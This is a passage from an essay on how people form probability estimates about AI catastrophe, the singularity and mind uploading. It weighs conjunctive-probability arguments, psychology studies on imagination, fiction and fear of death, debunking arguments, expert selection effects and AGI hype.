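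Soares also pointed out that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as requiring several things all to be true, and survival as the outcome if any of them is false. We could equally say that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and deal with it competently. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares offered only as an illustration, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

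Carlsmith replied that this depends on survival really requiring all three. If humanity had an even chance of surviving without them, the total chance of survival would be

$$0.225 + 0.775 \times 0.5 \approx 61\%$$

He thinks arguments differ in how many separate conditions they really contain. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you is truly conjunctive, so it is right to multiply the probabilities of its parts. If one underlying fact would make several steps succeed together, a good argument should make that fact a premise. Soares had argued that there is only a narrow range of ability in which AI could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this, and said he was thinking of revising his probability for the fifth premise to link it more closely to the fourth.

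A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and divided its argument into five stages. He gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training will fail to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods will fail too, a 40% chance that nobody will shut it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives a 2.6% chance that all five happen. He said he had avoided the fallacy by assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed.

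Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, doubted that he had adjusted his numbers enough. Harms showed that the same method can also produce alarming estimates. Someone could give humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and end up with a 63% chance that it kills everyone. But nobody has a good reason to choose 99% over 99.99%, which would give a total risk of about 1%.

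### Three factors for the singularity

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, used stages to find a range of credences that he thought reasonable. He defined the singularity by three events: people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years (A), those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent (B), and this transforms the world beyond recognition (C). Since each event requires the one before it,

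$$P(C) = P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

Nielsen argued that nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify a probability below 10% or above 90% for either of the first two factors. He allowed 20% to 90% for the last. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70%. Narrower limits, which he thought more moderate, gave a range of roughly 1% to 50%. He concluded that even a determined sceptic has to treat the singularity as a serious possibility or show in detail why it won't happen.

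This is a good reply to people who dismiss the singularity because it sounds like science fiction, but the range depends heavily on the number of factors. If Nielsen had used a single question and allowed any answer from 10% to 90%, the lowest reasonable probability would have been 10%. With six factors, each with the same limits, it would have been one in a million. These limits also prevent any claim divided into three parts from receiving a very low probability, however little evidence there is for it.

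The evidence on the first factor has changed since 2011. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel now puts the probability of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at about 80%, though its milestone is only similar to Nielsen's and its period is slightly shorter. Using 80% for that factor and keeping Nielsen's wider limits for the others gives a range of 1.6% to 65%. All the remaining width comes from uncertainty about whether the machines would rapidly improve themselves and whether that would transform the world. David Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns applies to the question of rapid improvement.

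## Do imagination, fiction and fear of death change what people believe?

Carlsmith's six premises and Nielsen's three factors are useful only if someone assigns them probabilities. Critics suspect that vivid stories and a wish to escape death raise those probabilities. Psychologists have tested parts of this suspicion, mostly on students and mostly with questions unrelated to AI.

### Imagining an outcome

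Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). The students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference.

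Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily it comes to mind. The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a different mechanism in a review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that to imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well the evidence fits, neglecting the alternatives. Some of their extra confidence remains after they drop the assumption. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true will raise their confidence in it, and reading a scenario is presumably such a task. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) cite several studies in which merely naming a possible future event made people consider it more likely.

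Repetition may add to the effect. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), 22 participants rated future events they had imagined often as more plausible, on average, than those they had imagined less often (2.93 versus 2.60). People who write or discuss AI scenarios for a living imagine the same few futures far more often than the participants did.

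But imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study, *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about concrete symptoms, such as muscle aches and headaches, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who also tried to imagine having them thought they were more likely to catch the illness if the symptoms were concrete, and less likely if they were vague.

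This is some of the best experimental support for Bostrom's good-story bias, but it doesn't imply that people overrate every AI catastrophe. Although a war against robots is easy to picture, it is very hard to picture a machine killing everyone by a method no human would think of, and a sceptic who tries and fails may become more sceptical.

The illness was invented, so the students had almost nothing except their imaginations to go on. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts are harder to sway. He had specialists on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios of those countries' futures. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 1, which is impossible. For example, an expert might start with 50% for Quebec staying in Canada on the existing terms, 30% for a new settlement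 and 20% for secession. After imagining how each could come about, she might raise them to 60%, 45% and 35%, which total 140% even though each number might seem reasonable by itself.

The effect was larger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but they could see some merit in every scenario, and the exercise made their forecasts worse. So expertise doesn't protect people from this error, and an open mind may make it more likely. Anyone who reads "AI 2027" and then several rival scenarios should check that their credences still add up to 1.

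### Training in scenarios and training in probability

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test comparing two ways of teaching people to forecast. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that began in September 2011, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as Silvio Berlusconi resigning as Italian prime minister by a given date. In the first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive either no training, about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, or about 45 minutes of training in probability.

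The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The probability course taught people to start from how similar cases had turned out, average several estimates where they could, and watch for overconfidence.

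The team graded forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 90% probability and it happens, the score is

$$(0.9 - 1)^2 + (0.1 - 0)^2 = 0.02$$

If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Lower scores are better, and anyone who gives every yes-or-no question 50% scores 0.5. Both courses improved accuracy over the year, and the probability course improved it more. The table gives average scores for forecasts made at two stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

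| Training in the first year | Working alone, first week | Working alone, middle two weeks | In a team, first week | In a team, middle two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In these figures, probability training helped throughout, while scenario training helped in the first week and made no difference in the middle weeks. Perhaps thinking up possibilities is most useful when a question is new. In the second year the team dropped the scenario course and kept the probability course, and people who took it again did better than people without training.

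These are good experiments, with random assignment, real events and large samples, and they are evidence that thinking in scenarios does not always do harm. Mellers and colleagues' course combined scenarios with warnings about their dangers, which may be why it helped when Tetlock's exercises had not. But the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and nobody has shown that either course improves forecasts about 2050. The main lesson of the better one, to start from similar cases, is hard to apply to an intelligence explosion because people don't agree on which cases are similar.

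### Stories, films and beliefs

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported the best-known experiments on absorption in fiction in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They use "transportation" to mean being so absorbed in a story that one loses track of one's surroundings. Participants read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted the story, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Presenting the story as fact rather than fiction made little difference.

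Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed people were and had only mixed success when they tried to change it. Readers who already feared psychiatric patients may therefore have found the story more gripping because of that belief. Experiments that randomly assign people to a story avoid this problem. In a 2016 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard found an average correlation of about 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, an effect far too small to turn most doubters into believers. If half of all people hold a belief, a correlation of that size means about 58% of those who read the story hold it, compared with about 42% of those who don't read it.

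A story's influence might grow over time. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave about 80 students a story containing false claims about the world. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007) reports that the claims had more influence after two weeks than immediately after reading. One explanation is that people remember a claim for longer than they remember that it came from fiction. This would support the critics' case, since few people could say which of their ideas about robots came from films they saw when they were young. However, the sample was small, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker found stronger evidence that the effects of stories last than that they grow.

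People seem to overestimate how many people die from dramatic causes. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, Americans judged that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about twenty times as many. News coverage is a more likely explanation than novels, because tornadoes make the news and asthma seldom does.

A disaster film gives a closer test of whether fiction makes people think a catastrophe is more likely. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change brings on an ice age within days. An American survey by Anthony Leiserowitz found that people who had seen the film rated several of its disasters as more likely than other people did. But the viewers had chosen to see it, so they may have differed from the others beforehand. Thomas Lowe and colleagues used a better design in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), questioning British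 cinema-goers before and after a showing. Viewers came out more worried about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. Perhaps the film was so exaggerated that it made the real forecasts seem like fiction too.

Worry and credence can therefore move in opposite directions, so it is risky to use one to measure the other. This matters for the main experiment on fiction and dangerous machines, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), in which Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed about 1,000 American adults. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Young and Carpenter also mentioned such films in some versions of the questionnaire. The references had little effect on people in general, but they increased opposition among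 heavy consumers of science fiction.

Someone can oppose autonomous weapons because they might kill the wrong people, and still think there is almost no chance of a machine revolt. The experiment suggests that films give some people a ready-made comparison, as *The Terminator* did for the people Yudkowsky argued with, but it doesn't show that the comparison changes how likely they think a revolt is.

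### Who approves of mind uploading

Psychologists have studied attitudes to brain emulation more directly, starting with *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018), which reports four studies of 952 people in total. The participants were 268 Americans recruited online, two groups of 160 and 221 people at a public library in Espoo, Finland, and 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations. They all read a story, based on a passage by Hans Moravec, in which tiny machines enter a scientist's brain and replace his neurons one at a time while copying each to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then rated his actions, for example on whether they were immoral or ought to be illegal.

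Interest in science fiction predicted approval in all four studies. After controlling for the other strong predictors, each extra point of interest on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 to 0.29 points more approval, also out of seven, or a difference of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 points between the least and most interested people. People who cared strongly about purity and decency were more likely to condemn the scientist, and so were people easily disgusted by sexual matters in the two studies that measured this. Laakasuo and colleagues also randomly varied details of the story, including whether the scientist uploaded himself to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, but these changes made no significant difference.

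The findings on disgust show that doubters have psychological motives too. Squeamishness is as good a reason to discount someone's hostility to uploading as a love of science fiction is to discount someone's enthusiasm for it.

Fear of death is central to the claim that uploading replaces religion, but the evidence is thin. Laakasuo's team measured it in only one of the four studies, the one with 221 library visitors. In one analysis, each extra point on a seven-point scale of death anxiety was associated with 0.15 of a point more approval of uploading, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.29. When the team controlled for sexual disgust, the figure fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

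The same study's result on suicide is hard to interpret. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people who condemn suicide approve more of uploading, which they take as a sign that people see uploading as a way of extending life. But they also say that higher scores on their scale mean greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is right, the positive relationship they found means that people who accept suicide approve more of uploading, and this part of their argument fails.

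The American study also roughly tests Cegłowski's claim that people accept such ideas because they enjoy abstract thinking. The team included a questionnaire about how much people enjoy and engage in reasoning, partly because many advocates of uploading gather around the LessWrong website. People who scored higher approved more of uploading, but the relationship disappeared once the team accounted for concern about purity. People who enjoy reasoning may be less bothered by violations of purity.

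In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 people a similar story and asked what they thought happens after death. Average approval on the seven-point scale was 4.58 among those who believed death is the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who expected an afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the universe approved somewhat less (correlation −0.19). The team had not planned these analyses and calls them exploratory.

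This pattern could arise because uploading appeals to people as a substitute for heaven, or because believers think that copying a soul is wrong or impossible, whatever they feel about dying. The 2023 analysis didn't include a measure of death anxiety, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the pattern counts against a simple version of Geraci's theory, in which apocalyptic religion makes uploading attractive. In the 2018 American sample, more religious people condemned uploading more strongly. Geraci could reply that a religious culture can influence people who have stopped believing. To test this, researchers would have to compare atheists from more and less religious backgrounds.

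Another study also found a link with science fiction. In *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues (2023) asked 257 German speakers whether they would use eight methods of improving the mind. Interest in science fiction had a correlation of 0.27 with willingness to use a group of five methods that included mind uploading, brain implants and gene editing, and 0.24 with willingness to use methods that take effort, such as memory training. Measured intelligence did not correlate with willingness to use the first group, so this sample gives no sign that uploading appeals especially to intelligent people. Uploading was unpopular, averaging 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 6.

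Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, repeated the work in two laboratory studies with 203 and 197 people, and published their hypotheses beforehand. The correlations with science fiction were between 0.23 and 0.32. They left out mind uploading because it would preserve a mind after death rather than improve one during life. The studies therefore confirmed that science-fiction fans are more open to enhancement in general, but did not test whether they are more open to uploading.

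In all these studies, causation could run in either direction. Novels may make uploading familiar and therefore acceptable, or people who already like radical technology may choose to read about it. Being young could also make people more likely both to read science fiction and to accept uploading, although the link usually remained when researchers controlled for age. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read science fiction for months, or follow teenagers before and after they discover it.

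A bigger limitation is that the claim about aesthetic pull concerns how likely people think uploading is, and neither approval of Moravec's scientist nor willingness to use the technology measures that. Someone may admire the scientist and be sure that nobody will ever do what he did, or think uploading is a form of suicide and also think it inevitable.

In their 2023 study, Grinschgl and colleagues asked participants how likely each method was to exist in the future, but their main analyses use only the answers about willingness. Their data are public, so someone could check whether people who like science fiction also rate uploading as more likely. This would still test the public rather than experts, but it would measure something much closer to the belief in question.

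### Forecasters and their own lifetimes

Zorpette's suspicion that forecasters choose dates early enough to save themselves is known as the Maes–Garreau law. In the 1990s the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that several colleagues who hoped to upload themselves expected the technology to arrive around the time they would turn seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and Kevin Kelly named the law after both of them in 2007.

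A 30-year-old who predicts human-level AI in twenty years expects to live to see it, but this is weak evidence for the law, because nearly everyone of that age who makes such a forecast expects the same, whatever their motives. The law predicts more specifically that the date will depend on the forecaster's age. Suppose everyone expects to live to 80 and wants to be rescued with five years to spare. A 30-year-old would then predict a wait of 45 years, and a 60-year-old a wait of 15. If both predict twenty years, the law is wrong about them.

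Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). From 257 predictions, some dating back to the early days of computing, they extracted 95 dates for the arrival of human-level AI. Where they knew the forecaster's age, they compared the predicted date with the year the forecaster could expect to die. If the law were true, the dates should have clustered just before that year. Only 12, or 22% of those they could check, fell within five years of it on either side. More than a third of the forecasters instead put AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts did this about as often as other people, and so did forecasters whose dates had already passed.

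Later evidence supports their conclusion. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, reviewed the same collection and concluded that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI. In its 2016 survey, researchers' seniority did not predict how soon they expected machines to outperform people at every task, but their home region did. Respondents from Asia expected it in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. Seniority is only a rough substitute for age, but if fear of death drove these predictions, older researchers should have given noticeably earlier dates.

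The tests don't rule out wishful thinking. Armstrong and Sotala studied published predictions of human-level AI, whereas Maes was talking about people who wanted to be uploaded, and there may be too few dated forecasts of uploading to test. A wish could also influence an individual even if it doesn't influence most forecasters. But as a general account of why people expect AI within decades, the lifetime claim did badly in its first careful test. The habit of saying "about twenty years" is worrying for a different reason, because it suggests that many forecasters choose a date near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to check soon.

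### Thinking about distant things

The economist Robin Hanson expects brain emulation and wrote *The Age of Em* (2016) about how a society of emulations would work, but he suspects that distance makes people think poorly about the far future. On his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he has often used construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, to explain why. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time, space, social relations or likelihood. In one of the original experiments, students tended to describe reading a science-fiction book tomorrow as turning pages, and reading one next year as broadening their horizons.

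Hanson calls the two styles "near" and "far". He argues that in far mode people use simple categories, ignore practical details, care more about ideals, and trust sweeping theories too much. This would explain why imagined futures are so often shiny, uniform and morally clear. It might also explain why many of the Americans polled by YouGov could call extinction by AI fairly likely and carry on as before, because far thoughts express values more than they guide daily action. Hanson's own remedy is to describe a distant future in near detail, and in his book he uses ordinary economics to work out what emulations would earn and where they would live. The detail may improve his reasoning about each part, but under the conjunction rule it cannot make the whole scenario more likely.

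Construal level theory doesn't clearly predict that distance makes people believe in a singularity. In 2009 Cheryl Wakslak and Trope reported experiments in which people in an abstract frame of mind judged events to be less probable. If this is right, abstract thinking should make people too sceptical about brain emulation. Hanson's claim that far mode makes people overconfident in grand theories could still be true, but it needs separate evidence.

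Construal-level theory has also had mixed results in replication. A 2015 meta-analysis of 267 experiments, led by Courtney Soderberg, found that distance changed how abstractly people thought by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful experiments and leave out failures, and concluded that both the effects and the evidence for them had been much exaggerated.

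Larger new experiments suggest the same. In one that Amy Sánchez and colleagues published in 2021, with the analysis fixed in advance, thinking about a day a year away made people prefer more abstract descriptions than thinking about the next day, but the effect was only 0.28 of a standard deviation. In 2020, Sofia Calderon and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce the experiments in which people thought more abstractly about unlikely events. That failure matters more here because Hanson's explanation covers events that are improbable as well as remote.

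Hanson may still be right about how people picture the future. The clean white corridors of science-fiction films, for example, look little like a real office. But the theory now gives his explanation only modest support. Most of its experiments compare how people think about tomorrow and next year, so they provide little evidence about how people think about 2045, and even less about how they think about a society of emulations.

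### The missing studies of experts

None of these studies tested whether AI researchers or neuroscientists give more credence to brain emulation, an intelligence explosion or hostile AI if they like science fiction, enjoy long arguments or fear death. Tetlock's specialists studied countries, and the participants in the mind-uploading studies were members of the public. Critics who say that Hubinger, Bostrom or Kurzweil believe what they do because they find the ideas aesthetically appealing are therefore applying a result about students to people who have spent years on the subject. Those years might have made them less suggestible, or might have strengthened their belief by leading them to imagine the same outcome thousands of times.

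A simple version of the missing study could be run cheaply by asking the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters ten minutes of questions about their reading and their feelings about death. This would show whether the pattern found in the public also exists among them. The panel is large enough, since Grinschgl and colleagues calculated that they needed 193 participants for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, which is slightly weaker than the ones they found. The study should include people who expect little from AI, because they may have emotional reasons for their view too.

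If experts who love science fiction did give higher probabilities, researchers would still have to find out whether the fiction had misled those experts. They could compare the experts' past forecasts with what happened. Forecasts of AI progress that were consistently too high would support the critics. If the forecasts were more accurate than those of their colleagues, an interest in science fiction may have helped these experts take seriously something that others dismissed too soon.

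## Does explaining a belief's origin count against it?

Suppose such a study found that a taste for grand stories had led many experts to believe in the singularity. Critics would feel vindicated, even though the finding would be about the experts and whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on the machines. Philosophers have tried to work out when learning why people believe something should change our confidence in it.

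### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim only by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of opposing smoking bans because the Nazis introduced one. The argument fails because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and scientists would have discovered this even if the Nazi party had never existed.

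Accepting a claim because it has an admirable origin is equally a mistake. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would otherwise lose her seat. Whether the position is right doesn't depend on her motive, and it still wouldn't if she had shown courage by taking a position that lost her campaign donations.

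Yet a belief's origin is sometimes an excellent reason to think it is true, as when a man with good eyesight believes that the cat is on the mat because he saw it there in daylight from a few feet away. Klement points out that it is much harder to use a belief's origin to show that it is false, because the process that produced it would have to be wrong more often than right. Wishful thinking usually isn't that unreliable, and neither is a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, which is right about half the time. If a man believes in the singularity because the toy's answer was yes, the origin of his belief is no evidence for or against the singularity.

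Klement allows an exception for astrologers who make very detailed predictions about someone's life. These predictions are usually wrong because the conjunction rule implies that a detailed prediction with no evidence behind it is very unlikely to come true. For the same reason, a forecast that copies its date and plot from a novel is probably wrong, but this doesn't count against the general claim that an intelligence explosion will happen.

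### The debunking argument

A debunking explanation accounts for someone's belief without assuming that the belief is true. It can support an argument that the person has no good reason for the belief, which is a weaker claim than that the belief is false. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out the general form of such arguments. For a woman who loves science fiction, the argument runs roughly as follows.

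1. Her taste for grand stories explains why she believes that the singularity is coming.
2. That taste would have led her to the same belief whether or not the singularity was coming.
3. A belief that arises in this way lacks support.
4. Therefore, she should become less confident in it.

A critic has to show that her taste explains the belief so completely that it leaves no room for evidence. Showing that it played some part is not enough. Kahane remarks that Albert Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. The psychological studies of mind uploading come nowhere near showing this kind of complete explanation. Even a correlation of 0.3 between interest in science fiction and approval of a technology accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people.

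Stories can also influence what happens. Grba complains that science fiction gives young people enjoyable fantasies that they then try to make real as adults, and notes that some universities use it to introduce students to AI. If he is right, the novels that make people expect thinking machines also make such machines somewhat more likely. Robert Goddard, who built the first liquid-fuelled rocket, became interested in space after reading H. G. Wells. But enthusiasm can only lead people to attempt something, and many attempts fail.

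Kahane thinks debunking arguments work best against beliefs for which people can give no further reasons. In ethics, people often defend a belief by saying that it just seems right, so explaining away that impression may leave the belief without support. Forecasts about AI are different because people can check many of the arguments and measurements behind them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) about the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky thinks we do need to consider where an idea came from when the evidence is less clear. The evidence for the singularity is far weaker than the evidence for benzene's structure, so its believers can't dismiss questions about their motives as a fallacy.

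### How much confidence should fall

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when learning about such a motive should make someone less confident. In her main example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a video and then read data that convinces you that pets help chronically ill elderly people. The experimenters later email to say that half the participants saw subliminal cues in the video that made them misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in.

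You can't reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the lucky half, because that argument assumes the belief in question. Vavova's principle is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think you are mistaken. The mere possibility of bias isn't enough, since anyone might be biased about anything, but the email makes it probable that you are mistaken.

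A programmer might discover the singularity at fifteen in Vernor Vinge's novels and believe in it for years only because she loves the books. During those years the debunking argument applies to her in full. At thirty she reads I. J. Good, David Chalmers and their critics, and finds the case for an intelligence explosion convincing. The novels explain why she looked into the question, but her belief may now rest on the arguments. Kahane calls this post hoc justification and contrasts it with rationalisation, in which the original motive also determines which arguments seem good.

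Suppose that before reading the arguments, and leaving the novels aside, she would have given an intelligence explosion this century a probability of 10%. A careful reader has a 90% chance of finding the case convincing if the explosion is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If she read carefully, her credence should now be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 25\%$$

But perhaps the novels made her so eager to agree that she had an 80% chance of being convinced even if no explosion is coming. In that case her credence should be only 11%. If she thinks it equally likely that she read carefully or eagerly, her credence should be about 15%. In this example, it should not fall below her original 10% however eager she was, because a bias towards believing something is not evidence that it is false.

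The programmer can look for signs of which kind of reader she was. Yudkowsky advises extreme suspicion if you reject a source but still believe everything it suggested to you. If she has dropped some of Vinge's ideas and can explain why she kept others, her checking probably made a difference. She could also give the arguments to a colleague who knows the subject but dislikes science fiction. The colleague's verdict would be the kind of independent evidence Vavova wants.

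### Explanations of disbelief

Kahane notes that the beliefs on both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations, and believers in the singularity have offered several for their opponents' views. *Denying the Singularity*, on the futurist website Transpolitica, suggests that fear of death and extinction makes critics welcome any argument that AI is overhyped or just another technology. It adds that many people want the human mind to be too special for a machine to match, perhaps because they still hope for an immortal soul.

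Critics have also used fear of death to explain why people believe in uploading. If the same fear can make one person expect to live for ever in a computer and another deny that AI will amount to much, we can't tell from someone's fear of death whether their credence is too high or too low. Transpolitica also offers no measurements showing that singularity critics fear death more than other people do.

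Yoshua Bengio describes his earlier doubts in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He recalls reading a draft of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument but carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way". Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within months he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

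Bengio thinks researchers look for reassurance because it is painful to consider that their life's work might be destructive. Unusually, he is describing his own motives, though people who change their minds may exaggerate how blind they used to be. He also says that he thinks constantly about his young grandchild and that biases probably still affect him. But he reports that he changed his forecast because of the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which other people could test.

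Ordinary explanations of disbelief would justify different corrections. People who reject a scenario because its strangeness makes them uncomfortable should raise their credence from nearly zero to the rate at which they think similarly strange claims come true, which may still be low. Others assume that the future will resemble the present, as Bengio did when he judged the danger by the systems in his laboratory. That assumption works well over short periods, so the correction should be small for short forecasts and larger for distant ones, especially when the technology is already changing quickly.

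Fear of ridicule affects what people say more than what they believe. The campaign group PauseAI says that accusations against people who worry about AI make others reluctant to speak, and that politicians may avoid the subject for fear of getting something wrong. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes an imaginary man who hears a frightened but clearly intelligent speaker on a podcast and dismisses him as one of "those anxious Luddites". If fear of ridicule often keeps people quiet, we should infer less from their silence and trust anonymous surveys more than public statements. The same would apply to a sceptic whose colleagues all expect catastrophe.

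People also neglect scale. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who thinks this way may see little difference between a disaster that kills thousands and one that kills everyone. They should reconsider how much to spend on prevention, but have no reason to change their estimate of how likely either disaster is.

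These explanations are plausible, but nobody has established how much of the scepticism about AI they account for. People who offer them also tend to have taken a side in the debate. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, and the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov warn that they are both "AI doomers" and so are more likely to notice wishful thinking and coping mechanisms in people who disagree with them.

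### Who becomes an expert

A profession's consensus can have a biased origin even if each member reasons well. Kahane reports an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experience. Most philosophers think our reluctance to plug in shows that pleasure isn't all that matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become philosophers, so the consensus partly reflects who stayed in the field.

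The same could happen in research on the dangers of AI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students already expect an AI catastrophe, and 10% of them go into AI safety, compared with 1% of the others. The field then has 20 members who expect a catastrophe and 8 who don't. An outsider would find that 71% of the specialists expect a catastrophe, although nobody had learned anything since joining.

Klement argues that the fact that people hold a belief can be evidence for it if the best explanation is that a reliable process produced the belief. Selection is another explanation for the specialists' agreement, so we should treat their agreement as weaker evidence. In the example, selection fully explains the 71%, so that figure shouldn't change our credence at all. A better measure would be how many specialists changed their minds after studying the question, and in which direction.

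Selection also affects who works at AI companies. People who think human-level AI is impossible seldom take jobs trying to build it, so employees' confidence that it is coming should count for somewhat less as evidence. The effect on their views about danger is less clear, because some worried people refuse such jobs and others take them to make AI safer.

Nobody seems to have measured these effects among AI experts, but there is some indirect evidence. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, the median researcher who had thought little about the subject was as worried as the median respondent overall. The tendency of worried people to study the danger can't easily explain that result, though it may help explain why some specialists give much higher estimates. It also can't explain why Bengio became worried, because he began his AI career in 1986 and had strong personal reasons to think his work was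 safe. But among thousands of researchers, a few will change their minds in any direction, so a few famous converts are weak evidence unless somebody also counts the researchers who became less worried.

### Who gains from the stories

Companies and investors have a financial interest in some of these beliefs. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which usually fades when a product disappoints, from "deep hype", the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Since nobody can check such a promise yet, it can attract money for years. A company can also recover from disappointment more easily when its promise is vague, because it can change what it says the technology is for.

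*The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly serve the financial interests of those trying to build it or add to the mystique of fringe ideologies. It cites a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to conspiracy thinking and calls AGI a dream "unmoored from reality".

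Even warnings that AI might end the world can be good for business, because they imply that the product is very powerful. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that those who speak most about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. But companies also gain if the public thinks the danger is imaginary. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio describes powerful lobbies against regulating AI. A company would presumably prefer its customers to believe that AI is about to transform the economy but doesn't need new laws.

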